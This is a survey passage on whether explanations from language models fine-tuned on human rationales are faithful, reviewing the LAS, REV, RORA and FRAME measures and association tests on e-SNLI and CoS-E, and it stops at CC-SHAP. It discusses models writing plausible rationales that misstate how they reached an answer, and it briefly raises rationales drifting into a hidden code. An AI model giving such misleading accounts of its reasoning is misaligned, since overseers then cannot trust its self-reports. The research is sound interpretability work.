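# Faithfulness of Explanations from Models Trained to Explain

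## What makes a model's explanation faithful?

A language model's explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters for any system that gives reasons, including models trained to give them. To train such a model, researchers start with a dataset in which people have written a short explanation for each correct answer. They then fine-tune an existing language model, continuing its training on these examples until it produces a reason with every answer. Researchers call this free-text reason a rationale or an explanation, and they call a single model that produces both the answer and the explanation a self-rationalizing model.

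Two datasets recur throughout this work. One is CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), which *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced. Crowd workers saw each question with its correct answer, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote down why the answer was right. For example, the choices for "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The correct answer is "have fun", and the human rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The first version covers 7,610 training questions and 950 development questions.

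The other, much larger dataset is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which added explanations to an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is contradiction. A worker explained, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Here too, the workers knew the label before they wrote. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the explanations by hand and found an error rate of just under 10% overall and nearly 20% among the entailment pairs.

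Fine-tuning on such data is simple. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another. They put the word "explain" before the input and added an explanation to the target output. For a film review that complains about the acting, the target becomes "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". If x is the input and y₁, y₂, … are the target's tokens (words or pieces of words), fine-tuning raises the sum of log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), the log-probability of each target token given the input and the preceding target tokens. The answer's tokens and the explanation's tokens have equal weight in this sum.

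### Arrangements of answer and rationale

Narang and colleagues' model is predict-first, meaning that it generates the answer and then a rationale conditioned on that answer. Camburu and colleagues had built an earlier version with recurrent networks, in which a classifier chose the label and a decoder then generated an explanation starting from that label. They trained both parts together on the loss α·L_label + (1 − α)·L_explanation, with α = 0.6. Accuracy was nearly the same with explanations (83.96%) as without them (84.01%).

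An explain-first model writes its rationale before its answer, so the answer can depend on the rationale. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out reasoning steps before it answers, has the same order. In that case, though, a prompt elicits the reasoning, and the model need not be fine-tuned on human rationales. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) writes a predict-first output as y ⊕ ε and an explain-first output as ε ⊕ y, where y is the answer, ε is the explanation and ⊕ joins two texts.

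Researchers can also train one model on both tasks and keep the outputs separate. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this with T5 in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. A single word at the start of the input determines whether the model answers or explains, and the training loss weights the two tasks equally. The model explains from the question alone in one variant, and from the question and its own answer in another.

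In a pipeline, one model writes a rationale and a second model answers from it. In Camburu and colleagues' version, the second model receives only the explanation. This is feasible for e-SNLI because the label can usually be inferred from the explanation's wording. A network given only the human explanations recovered 96.83% of the labels. Rajani and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT to write the explanation, then gave a BERT classifier both the explanation and the original question.

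That difference affects the causal relation between the rationale and the answer. In an explain-first model, one causal route runs from the input to the rationale and on to the answer. Another, the direct path, runs straight from the input to the answer, because the model can still see the question when it answers. The model could reach its answer entirely through the direct path, in which case the rationale would have no effect on it. A pipeline removes the direct path only if its second model never sees the question. In the system of Rajani and colleagues, the second model does see the question, so the direct path remains. In a predict-first model, the causal route runs from the answer to the rationale. With separate outputs, neither may influence the other, and they may be related only through the input and whatever internal features the two tasks share.

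*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden influences to this picture. It writes the answer as Y = f(X, U_Y) and the explanation as Z = g(X, Y, U_Z), where X is the prompt and the U terms stand for all other influences, such as the training data distribution, the model's tendencies and decoding noise. The paper's experiments use reinforcement learning rather than imitation of human rationales, but the equations fit any model that predicts first and then explains. An explanation's content can come from U_Z, for instance from a habit of writing what sounds right, and leave out what influenced Y.

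### What imitation rewards

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two standards that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They illustrated the difference with a text generator that learns from human explanations. Plausibility is the dominant property of its explanations, and their faithfulness is not guaranteed.

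The model is trained to match explanations written by people who knew the correct answer and were explaining that answer, not the model's reasoning. Two models that reach "contradiction" in entirely different ways get the same credit for the same explanation. This can go wrong with e-SNLI sentence pairs, because the people who wrote the original pairs left statistical cues in them. For example, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained networks that saw only the hypothesis and checked the first 100 test items. The networks got 66 labels right but only about 7 explanations. They concluded that explanations are much harder to produce from superficial cues than labels are, which seems correct. It also means that a network given both sentences could use a superficial cue for the label and the premise for the explanation. If it did so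 with "sleeping", an accurate explanation would have to mention that word, and training would penalize the explanation for differing from the human one.

Better annotators would not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation, so nobody can supply the right training labels. Cheah and colleagues add that the right labels would differ between models and change during training, since they depend on what the particular model does.

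The rationales may still be faithful. Both outputs of a self-rationalizing model come from the same weights, and the easiest solution to learn may be one that uses the same features for both. But Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, note that a large model could have enough spare capacity to learn labelling and rationale-writing equally well without sharing information between them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models that explain themselves, argues that real introspection is unlikely because the explanation comes from the same generating process as the answer, with no access to information about that process. This is probably too strong a claim about predict-first models. In a transformer, the rationale's tokens can draw on the internal states that produced the answer, so some of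 the relevant information is available, although training by imitation doesn't specifically reward the model for reporting it.

Narang and colleagues warn in their conclusion that their own model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of accurately describing what caused its decision. Raters judged that 90% of the e-SNLI explanations from their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, supported the label, compared with 78% of the human explanations. On CoS-E the figures were 30% and 16%, low partly because the human rationales in that dataset are so noisy. For a question about what one fills with ink to print, with the answer "printer", one worker's explanation was "health complications". But the raters judged only whether an explanation supported the predicted label, which does not show how the model arrived at that label.

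Hase and colleagues describe a case in which the correct answer is A and the model answers B. An explanation that supports A will resemble the human reference, so it will score higher on BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping phrases, than an explanation that supports B. Yet a case for A cannot be an accurate account of why the model chose B. With the sentence pair above, a model might answer "neutral" and then reproduce the worker's remark about sticks and hands word for word, which would give perfect overlap. Training does not prepare a predict-first model for these items either. Camburu and colleagues always put the correct label before the explanation during training and used the network's own label only at test time, so the network was never trained to explain a wrong answer. A reader can spot this kind of mismatch, but if the model answers "contradiction" because of one telltale word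 and then gives the worker's reason, the output looks flawless.

### Three claims under one word

Calling a rationale faithful can mean that it helps others predict the model's behavior, that it shares a cause with the answer, or that it causes the answer. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which studies prompted models that were not fine-tuned on human rationales, defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. Hase and colleagues had earlier asked only that the observer predict the model's answer to the same question. They designed their score, LAS, so that rationales that merely give the answer away cannot dominate the result. Defining faithfulness by prediction is appealing because people mostly want explanations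 in order to know what a system will do next.

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without being faithful, though. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, but every highlight would misstate what the model had relied on. An observer who knows the correct answers could also use the highlights to guess when the model had given them. Testing the observer on related inputs makes this harder, because the observer then needs information that also applies to the new input.

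An answer and its rationale share a cause if the same parts of the question and the same internal computation produce both. Wiegreffe and colleagues call this label-rationale association and treat it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. For example, both might depend on the word "empty-handed", the answer because that word often accompanies contradictions and the rationale because being empty-handed conflicts with holding a stick. The rationale would then give the wrong reason for the answer, even though the two share a cause. Explanatory faithfulness, as Siegel and colleagues call it, is a stricter standard that requires the explanation to reflect the model's decision-making. Researchers often check it by changing the input and seeing whether the explanation mentions a change that alters the answer.

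Siegel and colleagues reserve the term causal faithfulness for cases in which the answer also depends on the generated rationale. The rationale must therefore come before the answer, but this isn't sufficient, because the model can still answer directly from the question without using the rationale. Even when the answer does depend on the rationale, the text may not be informative, since a model could come to use words differently from human readers, either through gradual drift or as a hidden code.

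In a pipeline without a direct path from input to answer, the rationale can cause the answer without accurately giving the reason for it. The second model receives only the rationale, so the rationale certainly causes its answer. But Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that the first model can hardly write a reason for a label without implicitly choosing the label first. Camburu and colleagues give the example of "A woman is a person", which could explain an entailment (a woman is in the park, so a person is) or a contradiction (a woman is in the park, so it is false that nobody is). That sentence alone does not determine a label, but a differently worded explanation can signal the label much more clearly, and the second model then needs only to detect the signal. In that case the first model has made the decision, for reasons that may not appear in the rationale.

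By contrast, a predict-first model completes its answer before the rationale begins, so that particular rationale cannot have caused the answer. It can still be accurate, as a person's later account of a decision can be. Finding that the answer does not depend on the rationale is therefore not evidence that the rationale is unfaithful. Only the tests of prediction and of shared causes can provide evidence either way.

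### Faithfulness by degree

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that explanation methods should be graded by degree of faithfulness rather than judged simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and therefore loses information, so the two will always diverge on some inputs, and a researcher who looks for a counterexample will find one. Jacovi and Goldberg saw the literature settling into a pattern of showing that one method after another failed on constructed cases, which they considered unproductive. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn". Faithfulness could instead be graded by model and task (a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering) or by region of the input space, down to single inputs.

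The argument is sound, since a sentence of a dozen words cannot record everything that happens in a network with hundreds of millions of parameters. But it does not show how often explanations diverge from the model's computation or whether the divergence matters. An average can also hide failures that cluster in the cases where someone relies on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending and believes the attached reasons. If the explanation of that forecast were wrong, a high average score would be of little use to the judge, which is a reason to grade faithfulness by input.

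Recent work has kept the graded view, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts it explicitly, but nobody has settled on the scale. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* claims that the existing tests don't suit self-explanations at all. It still helps to match each test to the claim it bears on.

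| Claim | Kind of test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The rationale lets others predict the model | Simulatability: a person or a second model predicts the answers with and without the rationale |
| The rationale shares a cause with the answer | Association tests: add noise to the input or remove parts of it, and compare the effects on answer and rationale. Counterfactual inputs: change the question and check whether the rationale mentions what moved the answer |
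| The rationale causes the answer | Intervention on the rationale: edit, cut or replace it and see whether the answer changes |

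## Do the explanations help an observer predict the model's answer?

In a simulatability test, an observer, called a simulator, tries to predict the model's answer with the help of its explanation. Hase and colleagues say they were the first to run such a test on free-text explanations while controlling for explanations that give the answer away.

The most obvious measure is the simulator's accuracy when it sees both the question and the explanation, but this can be high for two reasons unrelated to the explanation's quality. The question may be so easy that the simulator could have predicted the answer without the explanation. Or the explanation may state the answer, or hint at it so strongly that the simulator can ignore the question. Researchers call this second problem label leakage. For example, the explanation "The answer is true" gives away the answer without giving any reason for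 it.

Leakage isn't always a fault, since a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 97% of human rationales leak on e-SNLI and about 85% on CoS-E. Discarding every leaking explanation would have left very little to test, so they kept them and adjusted the score instead.

### How LAS works

Their score is leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). For each item i, the simulator predicts the model's answer three times: from the question x and explanation e together, from x alone, and from e alone. The results are sᵢ(x, e), sᵢ(x) and sᵢ(e), each equal to 1 if the prediction matched the model's answer and 0 if it did not. The target is always the model's answer, even if it was wrong.

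The difference sᵢ(x, e) − sᵢ(x) is the explanation's effect on item i. It is +1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the choices are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". A model chose "exhaustion" and explained, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." The simulator predicted this answer only when given the explanation, so the item scored +1. Another question asks when people buy more products. The correct answer is "economic boom", but the crowd worker's explanation was "being able to use", which is the text of a wrong choice. The simulator's prediction was right without this explanation and wrong with it, so the item scored −1.

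The prediction from the explanation alone determines whether an explanation counts as leaking. If the simulator gets it right, the leakage indicator kᵢ = sᵢ(e) is 1. The items then fall into n₁ leaking and n₀ non-leaking ones, and LAS is the equal average of the mean effects in the two groups:

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) · Σ [sᵢ(x, e) − sᵢ(x)], summed over the items with kᵢ = 0

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) · Σ [sᵢ(x, e) − sᵢ(x)], summed over the items with kᵢ = 1

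LAS = ½ · (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose that 900 of a model's 1,000 rationales leak. On those items, the rationales raise the simulator's accuracy from 90% to 99%, a gain of 9 points. The other 100 lower its accuracy on their items from 75% to 60%, a loss of 15 points. Over all the items, the simulator goes from 885 correct predictions to 951, so the plain average gain is 6.6 points. LAS is (9 − 15)/2 = −3, which is negative because each non-leaking rationale counts nine times as much as each leaking one.

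Both figures are correct. The plain average measures how much these rationales help on this dataset, while LAS measures how much they would help if half of them leaked. Hase and colleagues weighted the groups equally so that the larger one, which is almost always the leaking group, would not dominate the score.

A single simulator, a T5-Base network with 220 million parameters, made all three predictions. Hase and colleagues trained it on the task model's answers and randomly removed either the question or the explanation from some of the training inputs. Without these removals, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and did worse from the question alone than a network trained only on questions. This weaker question-only performance would have made the explanations look more helpful than they were.

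### Scores for people and for four kinds of model

Hase and colleagues compared human rationales with those of four systems, each built from T5-Base and fine-tuned on human rationales. They used 10% of the training data for SNLI, whose sentence pairs e-SNLI annotated with explanations, and all of the training data for CommonsenseQA, whose explanations come from CoS-E. Each system's label combines MT or ST with RE or RA. An MT (multi-task) system is a single model with separate outputs, and an ST (serial-task) system is a pipeline whose second model also receives the question. RE (reasoning) systems generate the explanation from the question alone, while RA (rationalizing) systems also use an answer.

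ST-RE is therefore the pipeline of Rajani and colleagues, and MT-RA follows the design of Camburu and colleagues. ST-RA, which was new, writes an explanation arguing for each possible answer. A second model then scores each answer together with its explanation and picks the best. The table gives LAS in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanations | What the writer saw | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
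|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Question and correct answer | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| MT-RE | Question | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| MT-RA | Question and the model's answer | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| ST-RE | Question | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| ST-RA | Question and each candidate answer | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |

For the human row, the simulator's target was the dataset's correct label, since the workers were explaining that answer. Scores on the two datasets are not comparable, because the possible gain depends on how often the simulator fails without an explanation. With MT-RA's explanations, the simulator predicted 99.97% of the SNLI answers, but LAS was only 4.34 because most of those answers were predictable from the sentence pair alone.

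Most clearly, the rationalizing models did better than the reasoning models. Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two more random seeds, and in all three runs, on both datasets, MT-RA scored above MT-RE and ST-RA scored above ST-RE. MT-RE scored low because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. MT-RE writes its explanation without seeing its own answer, so the explanation can easily support a different one. ST-RE's explanations leaked mostly on items whose answers were already easy to predict, so they added little there.

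The sizes of the scores are much less certain. MT-RE's SNLI score was −15.83 in the first run but −5.55 and −4.66 in the others, and MT-RA's CommonsenseQA score ranged from −1.31 to 6.33. The confidence intervals do not include this variation because they reflect only the choice of test items. Hase and colleagues describe ST-RA as roughly human-level. That seems fair for SNLI, but on CommonsenseQA the human rationales scored about 3 to 8 points higher in every run.

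Similarity to human rationales did not predict LAS scores. On SNLI, the four systems had nearly identical BLEU scores, between 19.41 and 20.94, but their LAS scores differed by more than 22 points. Training models to explain using human rationales also had no detectable effect on task accuracy. The largest changes from a T5 model that only answered were −0.47 points on SNLI (p = 0.31) and −2.10 points on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.33).

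### People in place of the simulator

The explanations are meant for people, so three of the researchers checked T5 as a substitute for a human observer by doing its task themselves. They made 1,800 separate predictions on 600 items, which included human rationales and ST-RA's rationales from both datasets. Their judgments of which explanations leaked had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's. For the item-level effects (−1, 0 or +1), the correlation was 0.29.

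T5 gave 159 of the items a score of +1, but people agreed on only 50 of them and scored 0 on another 104, often because they could predict the answer without the explanation. Of the 214 explanations that T5 classed as non-leaking, 87 gave the answer away to a person. T5's score for a single item is therefore poor evidence about that item's explanation, even if averages over thousands of items are informative. People were also better at predicting human answers, while T5 was better at predicting model answers, with an average difference of 12.83 points.

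Hase and colleagues also collected 902 sets of ratings from crowd workers, who graded explanations from people and from all four systems on a five-point scale. The ratings were associated with leakage rather than LAS. When the simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone, the rating was 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 points higher on SNLI (p < 0.001 for both). The ratings were less strongly associated with the simulator's accuracy when it saw both the question and the explanation.

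Workers were instructed to rate how well an explanation supported the answer rather than whether it was literally true, which probably contributed to this result. An explanation that strongly supports an answer usually also reveals it. But many evaluations use the same criterion. Narang and colleagues, for example, asked raters whether an explanation supported the predicted label, so the high ratings for their e-SNLI explanations may partly reflect leakage.

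### Problems with the adjustment

LAS gives half its weight to the non-leaking group, however small that group is. If 97% of the human rationales for SNLI's 9,824 test items leak, about 295 items determine half of the score. On the SNLI development set, MT-RA scored 2.70 with an interval of ±8.59, so it is unclear whether its explanations helped. If every rationale leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

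The leakage indicator is also crude. The simulator has to choose an answer even when the explanation is uninformative, so with three choices it will be right by chance about a third of the time, and those explanations will count as leaking. Hase and colleagues tried a finer measure based on the simulator's probability for the model's answer. LAS typically changed by less than one point when they divided the items into 2 to 100 levels of leakage, so the cutoff seems to do little harm, at least on these data. A bigger problem is that neither version separates an explanation that restates the answer from one that gives a convincing reason for it. For example, the remark about holding a stick and not being empty-handed reveals that the label is contradiction, but it also explains why.

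The adjustment does not remove the benefit of leakage within the leaking group either, because LAS compares predictions made with a leaking explanation to predictions made with none. An explanation consisting only of "the answer is B" will raise the simulator's accuracy to nearly 100%, and all of this gain counts toward LAS₁. Equal weighting only limits the influence of such explanations to half the score.

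Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) showed this weakness in *REV* by deliberately testing empty explanations. They turned questions and their correct answers into statements such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." These statements give no reason for the answer, yet their LAS was quite high on ECQA, a later and better set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA. They also fine-tuned T5-Large on human rationales, training one model to explain before predicting and another to predict before explaining. The explain-first model had the higher LAS, but crowd workers who judged how much the explanations added ranked the predict-first model higher.

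Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, found something similar in a version of e-SNLI that replaces each premise with a photograph. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to explain a separate classifier's answers. Its explanations had a LAS of 0.047 (4.7 points) when it was given the photograph, hypothesis and label, and 0.068 (6.8 points) when it was given only the label. A generator given only the word "contradiction" cannot produce a reason specific to the example, so the label-only explanations should have scored far lower.

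### Problems with the simulator

Any such score also depends on the simulator. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5-Base with RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained language model, the score for the same human rationales on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09 (± 2.69). Sia and colleagues object to this dependence in principle, because the score changes even though the model and its explanation do not. The model under study cannot be its own simulator, because it would reproduce its answer from the question alone every time, and the explanation could not improve the prediction. The test therefore requires a different observer and the assumption that this observer reasons similarly to the model.

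*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) checked simulation scores in a case where the right result is known in advance, using the model's own answer as the explanation. No text could be more consistent with the answer, so a good measure should give it the highest possible score. The score should also change if someone alters the text's meaning, and it should stay about the same whether the model's answers are right or wrong. *FRAME* tested four measures against these three requirements, using T5-Base models fine-tuned on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E. One measure closely resembled that of Hase and colleagues but lacked the leakage adjustment.

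That measure did badly. On e-SNLI, giving the simulator the model's own answer improved its accuracy by only 9.10 points. Changing the meaning of this text moved the score by just 5.23 points, and the score differed by 32.97 points between questions the model answered correctly and questions it got wrong. None of the existing measures met all three requirements.

Chan and colleagues attributed this to pretraining. A simulator that starts as a pretrained language model can already predict many answers from the question, especially correct ones, which leaves little room for the explanation to help. When they used simulators that started with random weights, the gain on e-SNLI rose to 54.77 points, and the difference between right and wrong answers shrank to 1.85. To imitate this with people, they shifted every letter in 50 CoS-E questions by one place, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", and had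 five annotators learn the model's answers from a few examples. Seeing the model's answer raised the annotators' accuracy by 71.6 points, compared with 51.6 for ordinary text.

The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy has a serious drawback. A network trained from random weights on a few thousand commonsense questions is unlikely to follow an argument. It can learn to match words in the explanation to words in the choices, so it is better at detecting a stated answer than at using a reason. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that removing pretraining weakens the assumption that the simulator and the model reason alike.

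Their first requirement also conflicts with the purpose of LAS, which is to stop explanations from scoring well by giving away the answer. If every explanation were just the answer, all of them would leak and LAS would be undefined. Chan and colleagues treated leakage as a separate issue and did not test the adjustment for it, so their results are evidence against the underlying difference in accuracy rather than against LAS as a whole. They concluded that researchers should move beyond measuring whether a rationale is consistent with its label, since a consistent rationale can still reveal almost nothing about how the model reached its answer.

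### Removing leakage instead of averaging over it

Two later methods replaced the simulator's accuracy with the probability it assigns to the answer, which can detect smaller effects. For a question x, an answer y and a rationale r, Chen and colleagues build an empty rationale b that only combines x and y, like the sentence about mushrooms. They then train one evaluator on b and another on r and b together. The REV score is log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b), so it measures only what the rationale adds to a restatement. On ECQA, this score ranked human rationales and three kinds of model rationale in the same order as crowd workers did.

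But if b completely gives away the answer, a real reason can add nothing beyond the second term. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found this in *RORA* with StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Human rationales scored −0.038 on REV, while the bare statement of the answer scored 0.147.

RORA is designed to keep the evaluator from using words that leak the answer. It first trains a small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone and measures how much each word contributes to the prediction. A small model is too weak to learn much reasoning, so the words it relies on are likely to be shortcuts.

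Next, a T5 model rewrites those words as they would probably appear for each possible answer, leaving the rest of the rationale mostly unchanged. If a rationale ends in "The answer is True", one version keeps this ending and another says the opposite, but both retain the correct answer as the training label. The third step is to train the evaluator on all the versions together with the loss

L = Σ [Lᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Lᵉ(w · Φ)‖²], summed over the possible answers e, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

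Here Φ is the evaluator, Lᵉ is its ordinary prediction loss on the version written for answer e, and w rescales its output. The second term penalizes an evaluator that could improve on one version by rescaling its predictions for that version alone. An evaluator that relied on the rewritten words would do well on some versions and badly on others, so training pushes it to rely on the parts of the rationale that stay the same. The RORA score is the average of log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x) over the original test rationales, where Θ is a baseline trained without rationales.

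Jiang and colleagues compared four kinds of text on StrategyQA: human rationales, the same rationales with the answer added, a restatement of the question and answer, and the answer alone. LAS and RORA use different scales, so only the order and relative differences within each column are meaningful.

| Text on StrategyQA | LAS | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 0.024 | 0.115 |
| Human rationale plus the answer | undefined | 0.119 |
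| Restated question and answer | 0.131 | 0.043 |
| Answer alone | undefined | 0.038 |

LAS was more than five times as high for the restatement as for the human rationale, and it was undefined for the two kinds of text that always leaked the answer. On ECQA, LAS was defined for all four kinds of text, but it ranked them in nearly the reverse of the right order, with 0.506 for the bare answer and 0.365 for the human rationale. RORA scores were about the same for the human rationale with or without the added answer, and much lower for both kinds of empty text.

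RORA's scores also matched human ratings better than REV's did. Jiang and colleagues prompted four models that they had not fine-tuned for the purpose to write rationales for 229 StrategyQA items, and crowd workers rated how much information each rationale added. The correlation with individual ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV, so even RORA left most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. RORA also needs tuning, because with λ above 100 the evaluator could lose the useful parts of the rationale along with the leaks, and all the scores fell toward zero.

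Jiang and colleagues fixed the leakage problem, but they also changed what the score measures. Their experiments use the dataset's correct answer as the target, and the prompted models wrote rationales for question-answer pairs they were given. RORA as they used it therefore measures how informative a rationale is about the correct answer, whereas LAS measures how much an explanation helps predict a particular model's answer. Someone could train the RORA evaluator on a model's own answers, including its mistakes, but these experiments do not show how well that would work.

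Even a perfect correction for leakage would not show that a rationale caused an answer. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, MT-RA's explanations helped the simulator about as much as human rationales did on SNLI, even though MT-RA was designed so that its explanations had no influence on its answers.

### Two measures with the same name

Some later work uses the name LAS for a score without the leakage adjustment. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used distillation to train explain-first T5 models with 3 billion parameters on rationales from a larger model. It cites Hase and colleagues for LAS but describes the score as the simulator's accuracy with the rationale minus its accuracy without it, with no leakage indicator or separate groups. *SCOTT* also uses this difference to compare the larger model's rationales with the correct answers, which tests how well the rationales support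 the right answer rather than how the student behaves.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also used an unadjusted difference, calculated on correct answers, but Chen and colleagues give it a separate name, rationale quality. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024), which studies prompted models, keeps the original definition of LAS, which averages both groups with equal weight.

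The difference is large enough to reverse a conclusion. The 1,000 rationales in the example above would score +6.6 by the formula in *SCOTT* and −3 by the original one. Comparing published LAS scores therefore requires checking which formula each paper used. This includes the scores for PINTO, a system in which one model answers with the help of another's rationales.

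## Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same things inside the model?

A simulator reads only what a model writes, so its success cannot show whether the model used the same parts of the question for its answer and its explanation. To find that out, researchers have to disturb the model or look inside it. Wiegreffe and colleagues designed two tests to do this and applied them to T5-Base models fine-tuned on human rationales from e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E (v1.0 has three choices per question, v1.11 has five). The models are predict-first, a design the researchers focused on partly because their pipelines were less accurate.

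### Adding noise to the question

T5 first converts each token of the question into an embedding, a list of numbers. In the robustness equivalence test, the researchers add random noise to these numbers and measure how much it takes to make the answer and the rationale each fail. The noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ², so a larger σ² means more noise. If the same computation produces both outputs, they should fail at about the same noise level. If one still works after the other has failed, they are not strongly associated.

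Wiegreffe and colleagues assessed the answers by counting how many labels changed and how many were still correct. They assessed the rationales by rationale quality, the unadjusted gain in accuracy at predicting the correct label. They did not use the self-rationalizing model's own label as the target because heavy noise often left no recognizable label to predict.

On CoS-E v1.0, answers and rationales both held up to a variance of 15 and broke down by 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" at every level up to 15. Its rationale changed in wording (at 10 it was "eating a hamburger with friends is fun") but still supported the answer. At 20 the output was a jumble that ended in "a hamburger is a hamburger", and at 30 the model just repeated "a indigestion". The results on e-SNLI and CoS-E v1.11 were similar, and Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded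 that labels and rationales were highly associated.

This is weak evidence, because heavy noise can break two unrelated processes at once. If one T5 model were trained only to answer and another only to write rationales, they would share no computation, but they might well fail at similar noise levels because both would receive the same corrupted question. Wiegreffe and colleagues had trained a T5 model to write rationales without giving it the labels, and it would have made a useful comparison.

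The scoring method also links the two results. At high noise, label accuracy fell to 0, well below the 33% expected from guessing, because the model stopped writing the marker that separates the label from the rationale, and the researchers counted those labels as wrong. Some of the measured failure was therefore a general loss of the ability to write in the right format. The rationale quality score also depends on the label, because a rationale that perfectly explains a wrong answer will mislead a model that uses it to predict the correct one. Even without noise, the model's rationales on CoS-E v1.0 scored −6.21 points, compared with 21.26 for human rationales, and the model had answered about 35% of those questions incorrectly.

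Failing the test would not be conclusive either. A label is usually a word or two and a rationale is about a dozen, so noise could garble the rationale before the label even if both came from the same computation.

### Removing the most important words

The feature importance agreement test is more specific, because it identifies which words matter to each output. Let xᵢ be the embedding of input token i, and let ℓ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the model's score (its logit) for the k-th token that it writes. The gradient of ℓ⁽ᵏ⁾ with respect to xᵢ measures how much that score would change if the embedding changed very slightly. Adding up the sizes of these gradients gives the token's importance to each output:

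A_label(i) = Σ ‖∇_{xᵢ} ℓ⁽ᵏ⁾‖₁, summed over the tokens k of the label

A_rationale(i) = Σ ‖∇_{xᵢ} ℓ⁽ᵏ⁾‖₁, summed over the tokens k of the rationale

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens in every question, trained a new model on the masked questions, and tested it on masked questions. They retrained because a model that has never seen masked text might do badly just because the text is unfamiliar. As a baseline, they trained other models on questions with the same share of tokens masked at random.

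They first checked that the gradients identified useful words. Masking the tokens ranked most important to the label reduced label accuracy more than random masking did, and masking those ranked most important to the rationale damaged the rationales more than random masking did. They then tested how masking each set of tokens affected the other output. Masking the tokens most important to the rationale also reduced label accuracy more than random masking did, although less than masking those most important to the label. Masking the tokens most important to the label also damaged the rationales more than random masking did. These results held on all three datasets, so the models passed this test too.

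However, random masking is an easy baseline to beat. Many of the tokens it removes are words like "a" and "the", while almost any task about a hamburger with friends depends on "hamburger" and "friends". Two separate networks would probably both depend on those words. The retrained models are also new models, so their loss of accuracy shows that the masked words carry useful information, but does not quite show that the original model used them for both outputs.

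The standard for passing was also lenient. Wiegreffe and colleagues required a result "notably different from random" in only one of the two directions, and set no threshold for "notably". In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) criticize both tests for loose thresholds and for design choices that the tests' designers neither justified well nor varied.

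An answer and a rationale can depend on the same word for different reasons, as with "empty-handed" in the sentence pair about the stick. Even perfect agreement about which words matter would therefore not show how the model used them. Passing either test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, as Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparing contributions with CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank replaced the pass-or-fail comparison with a continuous score called CC-SHAP. It measures how similarly the input tokens contribute to the answer and to the explanation, without editing the question's wording or retraining the model.

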